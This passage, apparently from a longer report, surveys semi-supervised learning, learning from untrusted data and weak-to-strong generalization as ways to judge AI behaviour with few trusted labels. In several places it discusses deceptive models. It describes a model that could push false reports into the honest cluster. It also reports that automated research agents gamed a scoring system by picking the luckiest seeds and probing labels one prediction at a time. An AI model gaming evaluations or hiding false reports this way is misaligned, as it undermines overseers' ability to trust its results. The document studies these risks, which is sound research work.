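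Even where this strong assumption holds, Ben-David, Lu and Pál showed in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* that unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about *d*, the number of dimensions. Modern representations have thousands of dimensions, so this limit leaves room for a large reduction.

A related assumption, low-density separation, is that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few inputs. Ben-David and colleagues gave simple counterexamples in which each class is a single bell curve. If the curves have equal width and their centres are two standard deviations apart, the best boundary runs through the densest point of the combined data. In another example, the curves have different widths, and a boundary at the least dense point between them makes about a quarter more errors than the best one. With some less natural shapes, it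 makes twice as many errors as the best one. A learner that ignored the unlabelled data would do better after a modest number of labels.

Under the manifold assumption, the data lie near a curved surface, and closeness should be measured along that surface. Points on neighbouring coils of a spiral are close in a straight line but far apart along the coil, so they may well have different labels. If stray data fill the space between the coils, a method that spreads labels between nearby points will spread them from one coil to the next. If the correct label changes partway along a coil, the method will keep assigning the old label beyond that point.

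Co-training uses two descriptions of the same case, called views. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to classify web pages. One view was the words on the page, and the other was the words in links pointing to it. They assumed that either view would be enough to learn from, given enough labels. A classifier trained on the links can then label new pages for a classifier that reads the text, and vice versa.

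The original analysis also assumed that the views are independent once the true label is fixed. If the link classifier gets 20% of pages wrong, independence means those errors act as random noise in the text classifier's training labels. Among pages with any given wording, most labels are still right, and with enough pages the noise averages out. Without independence, the errors might all fall on pages that use a certain phrase, and the text classifier would learn to mislabel those pages.

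### What unlabelled data is worth without an assumption

Ben-David and colleagues also asked how much unlabelled data helps a learner that assumes nothing about how labels relate to inputs. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution, *p*(*x*), as though it had unlimited unlabelled data.

The simplest of their cases is a threshold rule, which labels every number up to some point *t* "yes" and every number above it "no". A learner that has only labelled examples can put its threshold at the largest number labelled yes. To get the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels, or about 300 for an error of 1% and a 95% guarantee. A learner that also knows *p*(*x*) can put its threshold at the point that splits the probability between the largest yes and the smallest no in half, and it needs about 185 labels for the same guarantee. Ben-David and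 colleagues proved that no method can improve on the first learner by much more than a factor of two when the target error is small.

The proof stretches the number line unevenly, which turns a threshold into another threshold and can turn any smooth distribution into a uniform one. So for this problem, data with two obvious clusters is no more informative in the worst case than data spread evenly, since the true threshold may run through the middle of a cluster.

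They found the same pattern, a saving of at most a constant factor, for rules made of several intervals, and conjectured that it holds for every class of rules. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, showed that the saving is bounded for any finite class but can grow without limit for classes of unlimited flexibility. The worst-case result still matters in practice, because a developer can't tell from the unlabelled data alone whether its clusters match the labels.

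### Self-training with pseudo-labels

In self-training, a model labels unlabelled data and then trains on those labels, which are called pseudo-labels. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines this with consistency training, which trains the model to give the same answer for an image and a distorted copy of it.

1. The model trains in the ordinary way on a batch of 64 labelled images, after slight random shifts and, for most datasets, flips.
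2. It classifies 448 unlabelled images, which have also been through slight shifts and flips.
3. Where it gives some class a probability of at least 95%, that class becomes the image's pseudo-label. The other images play no part in this step.
4. The program distorts the remaining images heavily, for instance by changing their colours and blanking out a patch.
5. The model trains to give the distorted image the pseudo-label that it gave the mild version.

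This repeats about a million times. Early on, few images pass the 95% threshold, so the model learns mostly from the trusted labels. As it becomes more confident, more images pass and it trains on more pseudo-labels.

Sohn and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared it with an older form of pseudo-labelling that uses a confidence threshold but not heavy distortion.

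| Trusted labels | Accuracy, older pseudo-labelling | Accuracy, FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | not tested | 88.61% |
| 250 | 50.22% | 94.93% |
| 4,000 | 83.91% | 95.69% |

These results were striking in 2020. Increasing the number of labels from 250 to 4,000 raised FixMatch's accuracy by less than a percentage point. The two methods used the same network and the same unlabelled photographs, so most of the difference between them at 250 labels presumably comes from the assumption that distortion doesn't change what a photograph shows. That assumption is very safe for photographs of frogs and lorries, and the people who chose the distortions knew this.

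The method needed more labels on harder problems. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, four labels per class gave only about 50% accuracy.

Accuracy also depended on which images had labels. With one random label per class on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 49% to 85%. Sohn and colleagues then sorted the training images from most to least typical of their class, using earlier models trained on every label. Ten labels on highly typical images gave a median accuracy of 78%, while ten on the least typical images gave 10%, no better than guessing. Nobody could choose labels this way in practice, since the sorting requires all the labels, but the experiment shows that a few labels can identify the clusters only if the labelled images are typical of them.

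### How early errors reinforce themselves

Self-training is prone to confirmation bias, in which a model reinforces its own errors, because nothing outside the model checks its pseudo-labels. For example, a classifier of agent reports might wrongly give each of 1,000 skilfully written false reports a 70% probability of being honest. These reports start below the 95% threshold for use in training, but training on honest reports with similar wording raises their probability. Once they pass the threshold, the classifier trains on 1,000 wrong labels. It then becomes more confident about these reports and others that resemble them, which pass the threshold too. If none of the 40 trusted labels falls in this group, no training signal counteracts the error.

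A stricter confidence threshold for pseudo-labels helps against errors the model is unsure about. In experiments by Sohn and colleagues, a low threshold let in more pseudo-labels but reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, so the quality of the pseudo-labels mattered more than their number. The threshold can't remove errors the model is confident about, because it relies on the model's own confidence.

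When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortions with slight ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then gradually fell to 12%. Runaway reinforcement would produce this pattern, although they didn't trace the cause. When they instead used heavy distortion to produce the pseudo-labels, training broke down early.

A developer can catch some pseudo-label errors by checking a random sample of accepted pseudo-labels against trusted labels. A rare class needs its own sample, because errors confined to it would barely affect the overall error rate.

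### When neighbours correct the errors

Self-training often produces a better model than the one that supplied the pseudo-labels. It isn't obvious why, since errors can spread. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which self-training is guaranteed to produce a better model.

They begin with the alterations that shouldn't change an input's label, such as a small shift of an image. Two inputs are neighbours if some altered version of one coincides with some altered version of the other. For a set *V* of inputs, *N*(*V*) is the set of all their neighbours. Write *P*ᵢ for the distribution of inputs in class *i*. The class satisfies (*a*, *c*)-expansion if every set *V* with *P*ᵢ(*V*) ≤ *a* has

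*P*ᵢ(*N*(*V*)) ≥ min( *c* · *P*ᵢ(*V*), 1 )

In words, any small part of a class has a neighbourhood in that class at least *c* times as large as itself, so no part is cut off from the rest. Wei and colleagues also assume separation, meaning that the allowed alterations change the true label for at most a small fraction μ of inputs.

Their theorem applies if the pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of the inputs in every class, and if every set up to the size of the worst class's errors expands by a factor of more than 3. The constant *c* in the theorem is that expansion factor, or one divided by the worst class's error rate if that is smaller. A classifier that strikes the best balance between fitting the pseudo-labels and giving neighbours the same answer then satisfies

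new error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) · old error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) · μ

If 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong in each class, *c* is 6 and μ is 0.1%, the new error is at most 4.2%. If μ is 1% instead, the limit rises to 6.4%. Some of the simple distributions that Wei and colleagues analyse, such as mixtures of bell curves, expand by a factor of 6. As *c* falls towards 3, the first term approaches the old error, and the bound no longer guarantees an improvement.

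The proof supposes that the new classifier copies the wrong pseudo-labels on some set *V*. Because the classifier treats neighbours alike, it must also give the wrong answer on the neighbours of *V*. By expansion, most of those neighbours lie outside the mistaken set and have correct pseudo-labels, so the classifier disagrees with those labels. If *V* is large enough, these disagreements outnumber the pseudo-labels it matched on *V*, and the classifier would have fitted the data better by correcting *V*.

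Without pseudo-labels, Wei and colleagues need only *c* > 1, with expansion for sets up to half of each class. A consistent classifier that also gives every class a sufficient share of the inputs then recovers the classes almost perfectly, but doesn't identify which class is which. A few trusted labels could identify them, as in the two-cluster example. Starting from pseudo-labels requires the stronger condition *c* > 3 because they might mislead the learner in the worst possible way.

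If expansion fails, some group of inputs has few neighbours outside itself, and a mistake that covers the whole group goes uncorrected. If separation fails, some neighbours have different true labels, and requiring the model to label them the same way forces errors. Developers can't easily check either condition. Expansion concerns the whole distribution, and the images in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore searched the output of an image generator and found images that a classifier got right near others that it got wrong. This makes expansion plausible for photographs, and researchers have since used expansion to explain how a strong model can outperform the weaker model that labelled its data.

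### When most of the data can't be trusted

So far the unlabelled inputs have been genuine. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, considered data that is mostly worthless or hostile. Of *n* data points, a share α comes from the distribution of interest, *p*\*. The rest can be anything, including points chosen by an adversary who has seen the good ones. The learner doesn't know which are which.

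If at most half the data is good (α ≤ 0.5), no method can guarantee a single correct answer. At α = 0.5, the adversary can make the bad data a copy of the good data, with every point shifted by the same large amount. The dataset then contains two equally plausible groups, and nothing in it shows which one is real.

Charikar and colleagues responded by relaxing the goal. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient method can output a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate to within a stated error. In semi-verified learning, the learner also receives a small number *k* of points verified to come from *p*\* and uses them to choose a single answer.

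The list can be short because an answer is credible only if at least a share α of the points looks as though it came from the corresponding distribution. Groups of points that support very different answers can't overlap much, so the data has room for only about 1/α such groups. This limits how many convincing fake answers an adversary can plant.

When only a fraction α of the data can be trusted and the rest may be hostile, a list of possible answers can still include one close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues proved that, for problems such as estimating an average, the list needs at most 1/((1 − ε)α) answers, where ε is a number up to 0.5 that the developer chooses. If α = 0.1, that allows 11 answers at ε = 0.1 and 20 at ε = 0.5. The guaranteed error bound is about 2.2 times as large for the shorter list.

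Choosing from a list of *m* answers takes about log *m* verified points. Suppose each point fits the right answer better than any particular wrong one 90% of the time, independently of the other points. With nine points, the chance that a particular wrong answer fits most of them better than the right one is about 0.09%. If the list has 20 answers, the chance that any of the 19 wrong ones does so is at most 1.7%. For a list of 20,000 answers, 23 points give at least the same assurance. This assumes that the answers are well separated, but when two are close together it hardly matters which one the learner picks.

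The main weakness of these methods was accuracy. If the good points have a spread of at most σ in every direction, the best estimate of their average on the list is within a constant times σ√(ln(2/α)/α) of the truth, or about 5.5σ times the constant when α = 0.1. This is useful in high dimensions, because a single good point in 1,000 dimensions can lie more than 30σ from the average. For classification with a linear rule, however, Charikar and colleagues found that their general guarantee was essentially vacuous. This matters for alignment because judging whether an output is acceptable is a classification problem.

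Later methods reduced the error to about √ln(1/α) standard deviations when the good data follow a bell curve with equal spread in every direction, and no method can do better with a list whose length is only polynomial in 1/α. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can reach any desired error ε. The list needs about

*L* = exp( *C* · ln²(1/α) / ε² )

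answers, where *C* is a constant, and they proved that no method can manage with a substantially shorter one. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The number of trusted points needed to choose from the list is proportional to (ln *L*)/ε².

With α = 0.1, an error of half a standard deviation and all constants set to 1, the list has about 1.6 billion answers, but about 85 trusted points are enough to choose among them. Averaging trusted points alone would take about 4,000 of them to reach the same error in 1,000 dimensions. For now, this is a theoretical result about how little trusted data could be enough. It is far from practical, because the number of untrusted points the method needs grows exponentially with the length of the list.

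### Many raters, few of them reliable

A model by Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, comes closer to human judgement. There are *n* yes-or-no questions, and each rater answers a random *r* of them. A share α of raters is reliable, each of their answers being wrong independently with probability at most *p*. The others may answer in any way, or collude. The learner also gets the true answers to a few random questions. Meister and Valiant proved that it can recover almost all the answers if

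α > 1/(2 − 2*p*)^*r*

and there are enough raters. If each rater answers ten questions and reliable raters never err, one reliable rater in 1,024 is just about the limit. If they err 10% of the time, the limit is one in 357. The number of verified answers doesn't depend on *n*.

For every set of *r* questions, the method considers all 2^*r* possible answer patterns and rules out any given by no more than a 1/2^*r* share of the raters who answered those questions. The reliable raters alone are enough to push the true pattern above that share, so the true pattern is kept and at least one other is ruled out. Repeating this for every set leaves a limited number of substantially different answer sheets, and the verified answers are used to choose one. If the share of reliable raters is at or below the 1/2^*r* limit, the unreliable raters can make all patterns equally common, leaving no information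 in the dataset.

However, this requires more than about *n*^*r* raters. With 1,000 questions and ten answers each, that is 10³⁰ raters. With two answers each, it is about a million, but then more than a quarter of the raters must be reliable, even if the reliable ones never err.

### Which assumptions fit judgements of AI behaviour

These theorems are about bell curves, photographs and product reviews. Judgements of AI behaviour could satisfy some of the same conditions, most plausibly for failures that nobody is trying to hide. For example, an agent that runs out of time may end hundreds of reports with the same vague sentence. Those reports would form a natural cluster, and a few labels could be enough to identify it.

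Consistency is harder to use for text than for photographs. Rewording a report usually leaves its truth unchanged, so reworded reports make good neighbours. But "all 212 tests passed" and "all 212 tests ran" differ by only one word, and the second can be true when the first is false. A method that treats every small edit as harmless violates separation in the cases that matter. Developers would have to allow only changes that they have good reason to think preserve the truth.

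The requirement that pseudo-labels be mostly right in every class is also hard to meet. If 1% of reports are false and a classifier misses 40% of those, it can still be 99.6% accurate overall. The theorem of Wei and colleagues gives no guarantee in this case, because more than a third of one class has wrong pseudo-labels.

Another problem is that the model developers are judging also produces the unlabelled data, so training can change the data, which doesn't happen when a classifier learns to sort photographs. If training rewards reports that look honest, false reports will tend to move into the honest cluster, and the unlabelled data will show one cluster instead of two. A deliberately deceptive model could aim for this. Pseudo-labelling the preference comparisons used to train reward models carries a similar risk whenever the model's outputs shift during training.

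Co-training needs views whose errors are unrelated. An agent's account of its work and a log that the agent can't edit might qualify. If the agent could edit the log, the same lie could appear in both. Two people who read the same persuasive report don't supply independent views either.

Semi-verified learning tolerates far more malicious data. Its theorems hold even when only a tenth of the raters are careful and the rest are lazy, paid to mislead or colluding. They don't cover a bias that the careful raters share. If a false report fools everyone who reads it, no rater is reliable on that report, and the list may not contain a correct answer.

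The verified points must also come from the same distribution as the good data. If a list contained both reporters from the diamond example, we couldn't use verified labels on easy scenes to choose between them.

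## Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

People who judge advanced AI systems may be less capable than the models trained on their labels. Their judgements are then weak labels, with errors caused by gaps in their knowledge. A model that fitted these labels perfectly would repeat every error. Since 2023, researchers have studied when a capable model does better than its supervisor, usually by using a small model as a stand-in for the human.

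### Measuring how much a student recovers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI chose tasks with known answers so that they could measure the outcome. Their experiments had three steps.

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on trusted labels. This weak supervisor then labelled examples it had not seen.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those weak labels alone.
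3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on trusted labels. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, stands for the best that model can do.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same steps and formula. In one of the original tests, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a simple classifier on top of a much better vision network. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images, the student on 64.2% and the ceiling model on 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so its PGR was 0.415. PGR is 0 when a student only matches its supervisor and negative when it does worse.

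Since PGR is a ratio, a higher value doesn't always mean a better model. A student built on a smaller vision network had a PGR of 0.578 but was right on only 60.7% of images. Its ceiling was 63.7%, so the gap to recover was smaller.

### Results on language, chess and preferences

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of up to about ten million. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

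| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | a confidence loss, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
| Chess | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
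| Reward modelling | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | first training the student on the text of the replies, without the preferences, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Strong models outperformed their weaker supervisors in almost every setting, which surprised many people in 2023. Results were weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers use human judgement. No single method of improving the results worked in every setting. For example, training a series of increasingly strong models, each on the previous model's labels, helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

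The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. For each example, the student trains towards a mixture of two targets:

target = (1 − *a*) · supervisor's label + *a* · student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% probability of being true and the student gives it 80%. Plain training pulls the student towards 30%. With *a* = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its own answer. The weight *a* starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student can first learn from the weak labels what the task is.

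This is close to self-training and carries the same risk of confirmation bias. It also assumes that the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, because it adjusts the rounding threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as true. When the supervisor and student were similar in size, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

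Suppose a student treats 100 similar questions alike, and its supervisor labels 70 of them correctly and 30 incorrectly, with no pattern to the mistakes. The majority answer fits those labels best, so the student gets all 100 right. If the 30 mistakes all concern questions with some feature that the student represents, it can learn the mistakes too and gets only 70 right. The student's advantage over its supervisor depends on being unable, or at least slow, to learn the pattern in the mistakes.

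Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this precise using the expansion condition from the theory of self-training. In their example, a crude supervisor labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words, copy the supervisor exactly and learn nothing about other reviews. A student that uses a pretrained language model's representations places a review close to its paraphrases, including those that contain neither word, so it can't easily label them differently.

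The theory assumes that the supervisor is wrong on fewer than half of the labelled cases in each class, that the student usually gives neighbouring cases the same answer, and that correctly labelled cases have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. Let α be the supervisor's error rate in a class. Let *c* measure that last condition: any large enough share of the correctly labelled cases on which the student is right must have neighbours making up at least *c* times that share of the wrongly labelled cases. If the student treats neighbours alike everywhere and fits the weak labels well enough, then

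student's error ≤ student's disagreement with supervisor + α(1 − 3*c*/2)

Among the negative reviews that the supervisor labelled, it was wrong on 11%, *c* was about 0.85, and the student disagreed with it on at most 12%. The formula gives an upper bound of about 9% on the student's error, and a tighter version gives 5%. The student's actual error was 4% in the worst of five runs. Among the labelled positive reviews, the supervisor was wrong on 33% and *c* was only about 0.5. The bound was 37%, higher than the supervisor's own error, so the theory did not guarantee any improvement. The student's error in the worst run was 35%. On reviews that the supervisor did not label, the student's worst error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, both better than guessing.

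So the same student, trained on the same rule, corrected its supervisor in one class but not in the other. Lang and colleagues could estimate *c* from a finite sample only because they knew which weak labels were wrong. A developer would need trusted labels to do the same.

### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

A different theory predicts the size of the improvement from how far the student departs from the labels it was trained on. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that predict a number, with error measured as the average squared difference. They proved that

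error(student, truth) ≤ error(supervisor, truth) − error(student, supervisor)

If the supervisor's squared error is 10 and the squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels is 4, the student's squared error is at most 6.

The proof treats each possible prediction rule as a point and squared error as squared distance. The student can learn any rule in some set, and training picks the point in that set closest to the supervisor. The theorem assumes that the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and that the true rule lies inside it. At the chosen point, the directions towards the supervisor and towards the true rule therefore form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras's theorem, extended to such angles, gives the inequality.

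Convexity holds when the student's representations stay fixed and training adjusts only a final linear layer, but it generally fails when training adjusts the whole network. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact best fit. Charikar and colleagues relaxed two conditions, letting the truth lie slightly outside the set and the sample of weak labels be finite. This adds error terms, and halving those that come from the sample takes about sixteen times as many weak labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification.

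The theorem is appealing because a developer can measure disagreement without any trusted labels. In experiments, the gain closely matched the disagreement. But disagreement doesn't show a gain unless the student is capable of learning the truth, since a student that answered at random would also often disagree with its supervisor. If a student is flexible enough to copy every weak label, no disagreement remains, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain.

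The two models may also know different things. A supervisor trained on trusted labels has learned about the task, while the student has broader knowledge from pretraining. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this complementary knowledge to explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor at 70%.

### What pretraining contributes

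All of these explanations rely on the student having useful representations before it sees a weak label. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the source of this advantage in a simplified model in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Each input is a long list of random numbers, and the inputs vary more along one direction than along any other. The correct answer depends only on the input's position along a target direction, and the curve relating the two is too complicated to learn from scratch. A standard statistical method for finding the direction of greatest variation takes the place of pretraining.

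The student learned almost nothing from a random start, even with trusted labels, when the number of examples grew only in proportion to the length of the list. When it started near the target direction, training on weak labels moved it closer until the supervisor's bias prevented further progress. The theorem requires the main direction of variation to be strong enough to detect and close enough to the target, the supervisor's bias to be limited, and the training steps to be small. For three example curves, the proof covered only starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target, depending on the curve, though simulations worked from as far as about 50 degrees.

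Yao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real language models, using 154 snapshots from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Models with about a billion parameters supplied weak labels about which replies were more helpful or harmless. On the helpfulness data, the first 15 or so Pythia snapshots failed to beat their supervisor, but later ones did, and the improvement eventually levelled off. Success also correlated with how well a linear classifier could read the correct answer from a snapshot's representations. This is partly to be expected, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of the frozen snapshots.

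In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) allowed the student's representations to change. Their student is a two-layer network, and the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task. Pretraining gives the student a small space of *s* dimensions that contains each task's relevant feature, but it doesn't identify the features within that space. The supervisor specializes in one task and has nearly found that task's feature. The student mostly generates inputs relevant to the same task.

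Under these assumptions, the student finds the feature with about *s*^(3/2) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With *s* = 100, that is roughly 1,000 examples, whether the full input has ten thousand dimensions or a million. The student also keeps what it knew about other tasks if enough of its neurons serve them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward can destroy related features. This supports the idea that weak labels can elicit knowledge a model already has. However, the student is not guaranteed to find the feature more precisely than the supervisor, so the result better explains why elicitation needs few labels than why a student can surpass its supervisor on the supervisor's speciality.

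### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had almost closed the gap on one version of the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used openly available models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters, as the student.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test used new examples from both, plus examples from two other datasets, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Two further tasks involved checking answers to maths and coding problems. The maths training problems came from DAPO-Math-17K, and some of the test problems came from AIME, a school competition. The coding task used problems from TACO, with harder problems in part of the test.

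In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and reached 0.97. They worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy started with a different, deliberately vague direction. Without these directions, the copies settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

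#### Using the order of the answers

The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93. It relies on the fact that the order of two replies doesn't change which one is better. Suppose a model gives reply A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and gives reply B a 70% chance when B comes first. The second answer implies a 30% chance for A, 60 points below the first, so the model's swap consistency is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the model had given B a 10% chance, the two answers would agree and its consistency would be 1.

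The method has five steps.

1. It applies contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth-like direction in the student's internal representations without labels, and uses the weak labels to decide which end of that direction means "better".
2. It gives more weight to examples where this direction and the weak label agree.
3. It trains the student once on the reweighted examples, showing both orders of each pair.
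4. It makes small random changes to the student's added parameters and moves towards the changes that make its answers both confident and swap-consistent on unlabelled examples.
5. It repeats all this with 16 random seeds and combines the predictions.

A good judge and one that always prefers the worse reply are both perfectly swap-consistent, so the weak labels are needed to tell them apart. Burns and colleagues had earlier trained students to answer reworded questions consistently and saw no improvement, so not every form of consistency helps.

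#### Using the student's own representations

A method that scored 0.75 turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from inside the untrained student. It then checks whether the embedding predicts the weak label, whether nearby examples have the same weak label, whether there are many nearby examples, and whether the supervisor was moderately uncertain. The student trains on the half of the examples that do best on these checks combined. This removes isolated mistakes, much as the theory of Lang and colleagues would suggest, but it would keep a mistake that the supervisor makes consistently across a cluster of examples.

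Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the supervisor's labels as noisy evidence. If the untrained student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, and a supervisor that is right 70% of the time picks B, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, so the method overrules the supervisor. It estimates the supervisor's reliability separately for different kinds of examples, trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process twice.

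#### Transfer and reward hacking

The agents' most effective method also worked on the other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code, where it relied on the student's poor initial judgements. The researchers could adjust settings for each new task but not change the methods.

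A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the noisy-witness method. They attribute the small gain to the model's initial preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the student had given A only 52%, the same supervisor would have lowered that to 32%, and the weak label would not have been corrected.

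The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time. Some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that happened to score highest, and some by changing one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which reveals the trusted label for that example. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

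Luck with random seeds alone probably doesn't explain the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. If seeds moved the score by a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 1,000 equally good runs would score only about 0.065 above their average. The result on maths is also hard to dismiss. The methods may need few labels once found, but the search for them relied on repeated feedback from trusted labels, which a developer wouldn't have on a task that nobody can judge.

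### When the student learns the mistakes

Burns and colleagues saw students copy their supervisors' errors during ordinary training. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15 over training to the end, but finding the peak requires trusted labels.

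They also kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed only the pattern of its mistakes. In one test, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce all the supervisor's errors, and it ended up only slightly more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels.

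In a more extreme test, every question included a sentence stating the supervisor's answer. The student could get a perfect training score by copying that answer, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. This is a small-scale version of the human simulator in the diamond example, since the student can easily predict its supervisor's answer.

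Labeling mistakes can also follow a superficial feature of the input. When all the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students learned the error much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. Hurried human raters could create a similar pattern by approving long reports because they look thorough, and the student would then learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

A student model may represent the right answer even when it gives the wrong one. On some of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with trusted labels on the student's representations reached 72% accuracy when the student had not been fine-tuned, and 78% when it had first been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fully fine-tuning the student on trusted labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels can apparently make the right answer easier to extract with trusted labels. The experiment doesn't show how few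 trusted labels would be enough.

### Unfamiliar cases

Supervisors in these experiments usually label the kind of data they were trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs with 19 types of corruption, such as a bad camera might produce. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor. Medical judgements could go wrong in the same way, for instance when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

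Jeon and colleagues' remedy uses several supervisors and learns how much to trust each. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree. Training then alternates between updating the student and updating the supervisors' weights to reduce the difference between the student's answers and the weighted labels. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the highest weight, although the method used no trusted labels for the new data. They report improvements of 33% to 57% over the best alternatives on shifted image, text and preference tasks.

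As in co-training, the supervisors' errors need to be unrelated. If every supervisor misreads a scan in the same way, the mistake counts as an easy example and the student trains on it first.

### Why accuracy isn't the same as value

Li and Cai (2026) argue in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the most accurate supervisor available can be the wrong choice, because the student inherits only the errors it can represent. Suppose the student can represent the truth and has two possible supervisors. The first has a squared error of 10, of which 9 lies in patterns the student can't represent. The second has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent. The student ends up with an error of 1 after learning from the first supervisor and 4 after learning from the second.

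In an example from the paper, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The theory covers squared error and learners whose predictions respond linearly to the labels, such as a linear layer on fixed representations. It doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network, though the experiments with random and imitable errors are consistent with the theory.

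Unlabelled data can't always show which supervisor is better. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, but different correct answers. Learning from a certain supervisor raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Someone without trusted labels sees the same data in both situations, so they can't know whether to train on that supervisor.

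The theorem of Charikar and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the student can represent the truth, but it can't in either situation. Even with that assumption, unlabelled data may not be enough to determine how to weight several supervisors.

A small number of trusted labels can be enough to choose weights for the candidate students. In the theory, the number of labels needed depends on how many directions the students differ in. With five supervisors, there are at most four such directions, however large the student's representation is. This is a good use for a small label budget, because the labels are needed only to choose among a few trained students, not to train one on the whole task.

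### How far small models resemble human supervisors

The experiments are about alignment only by analogy, and several parts of that analogy are doubtful.

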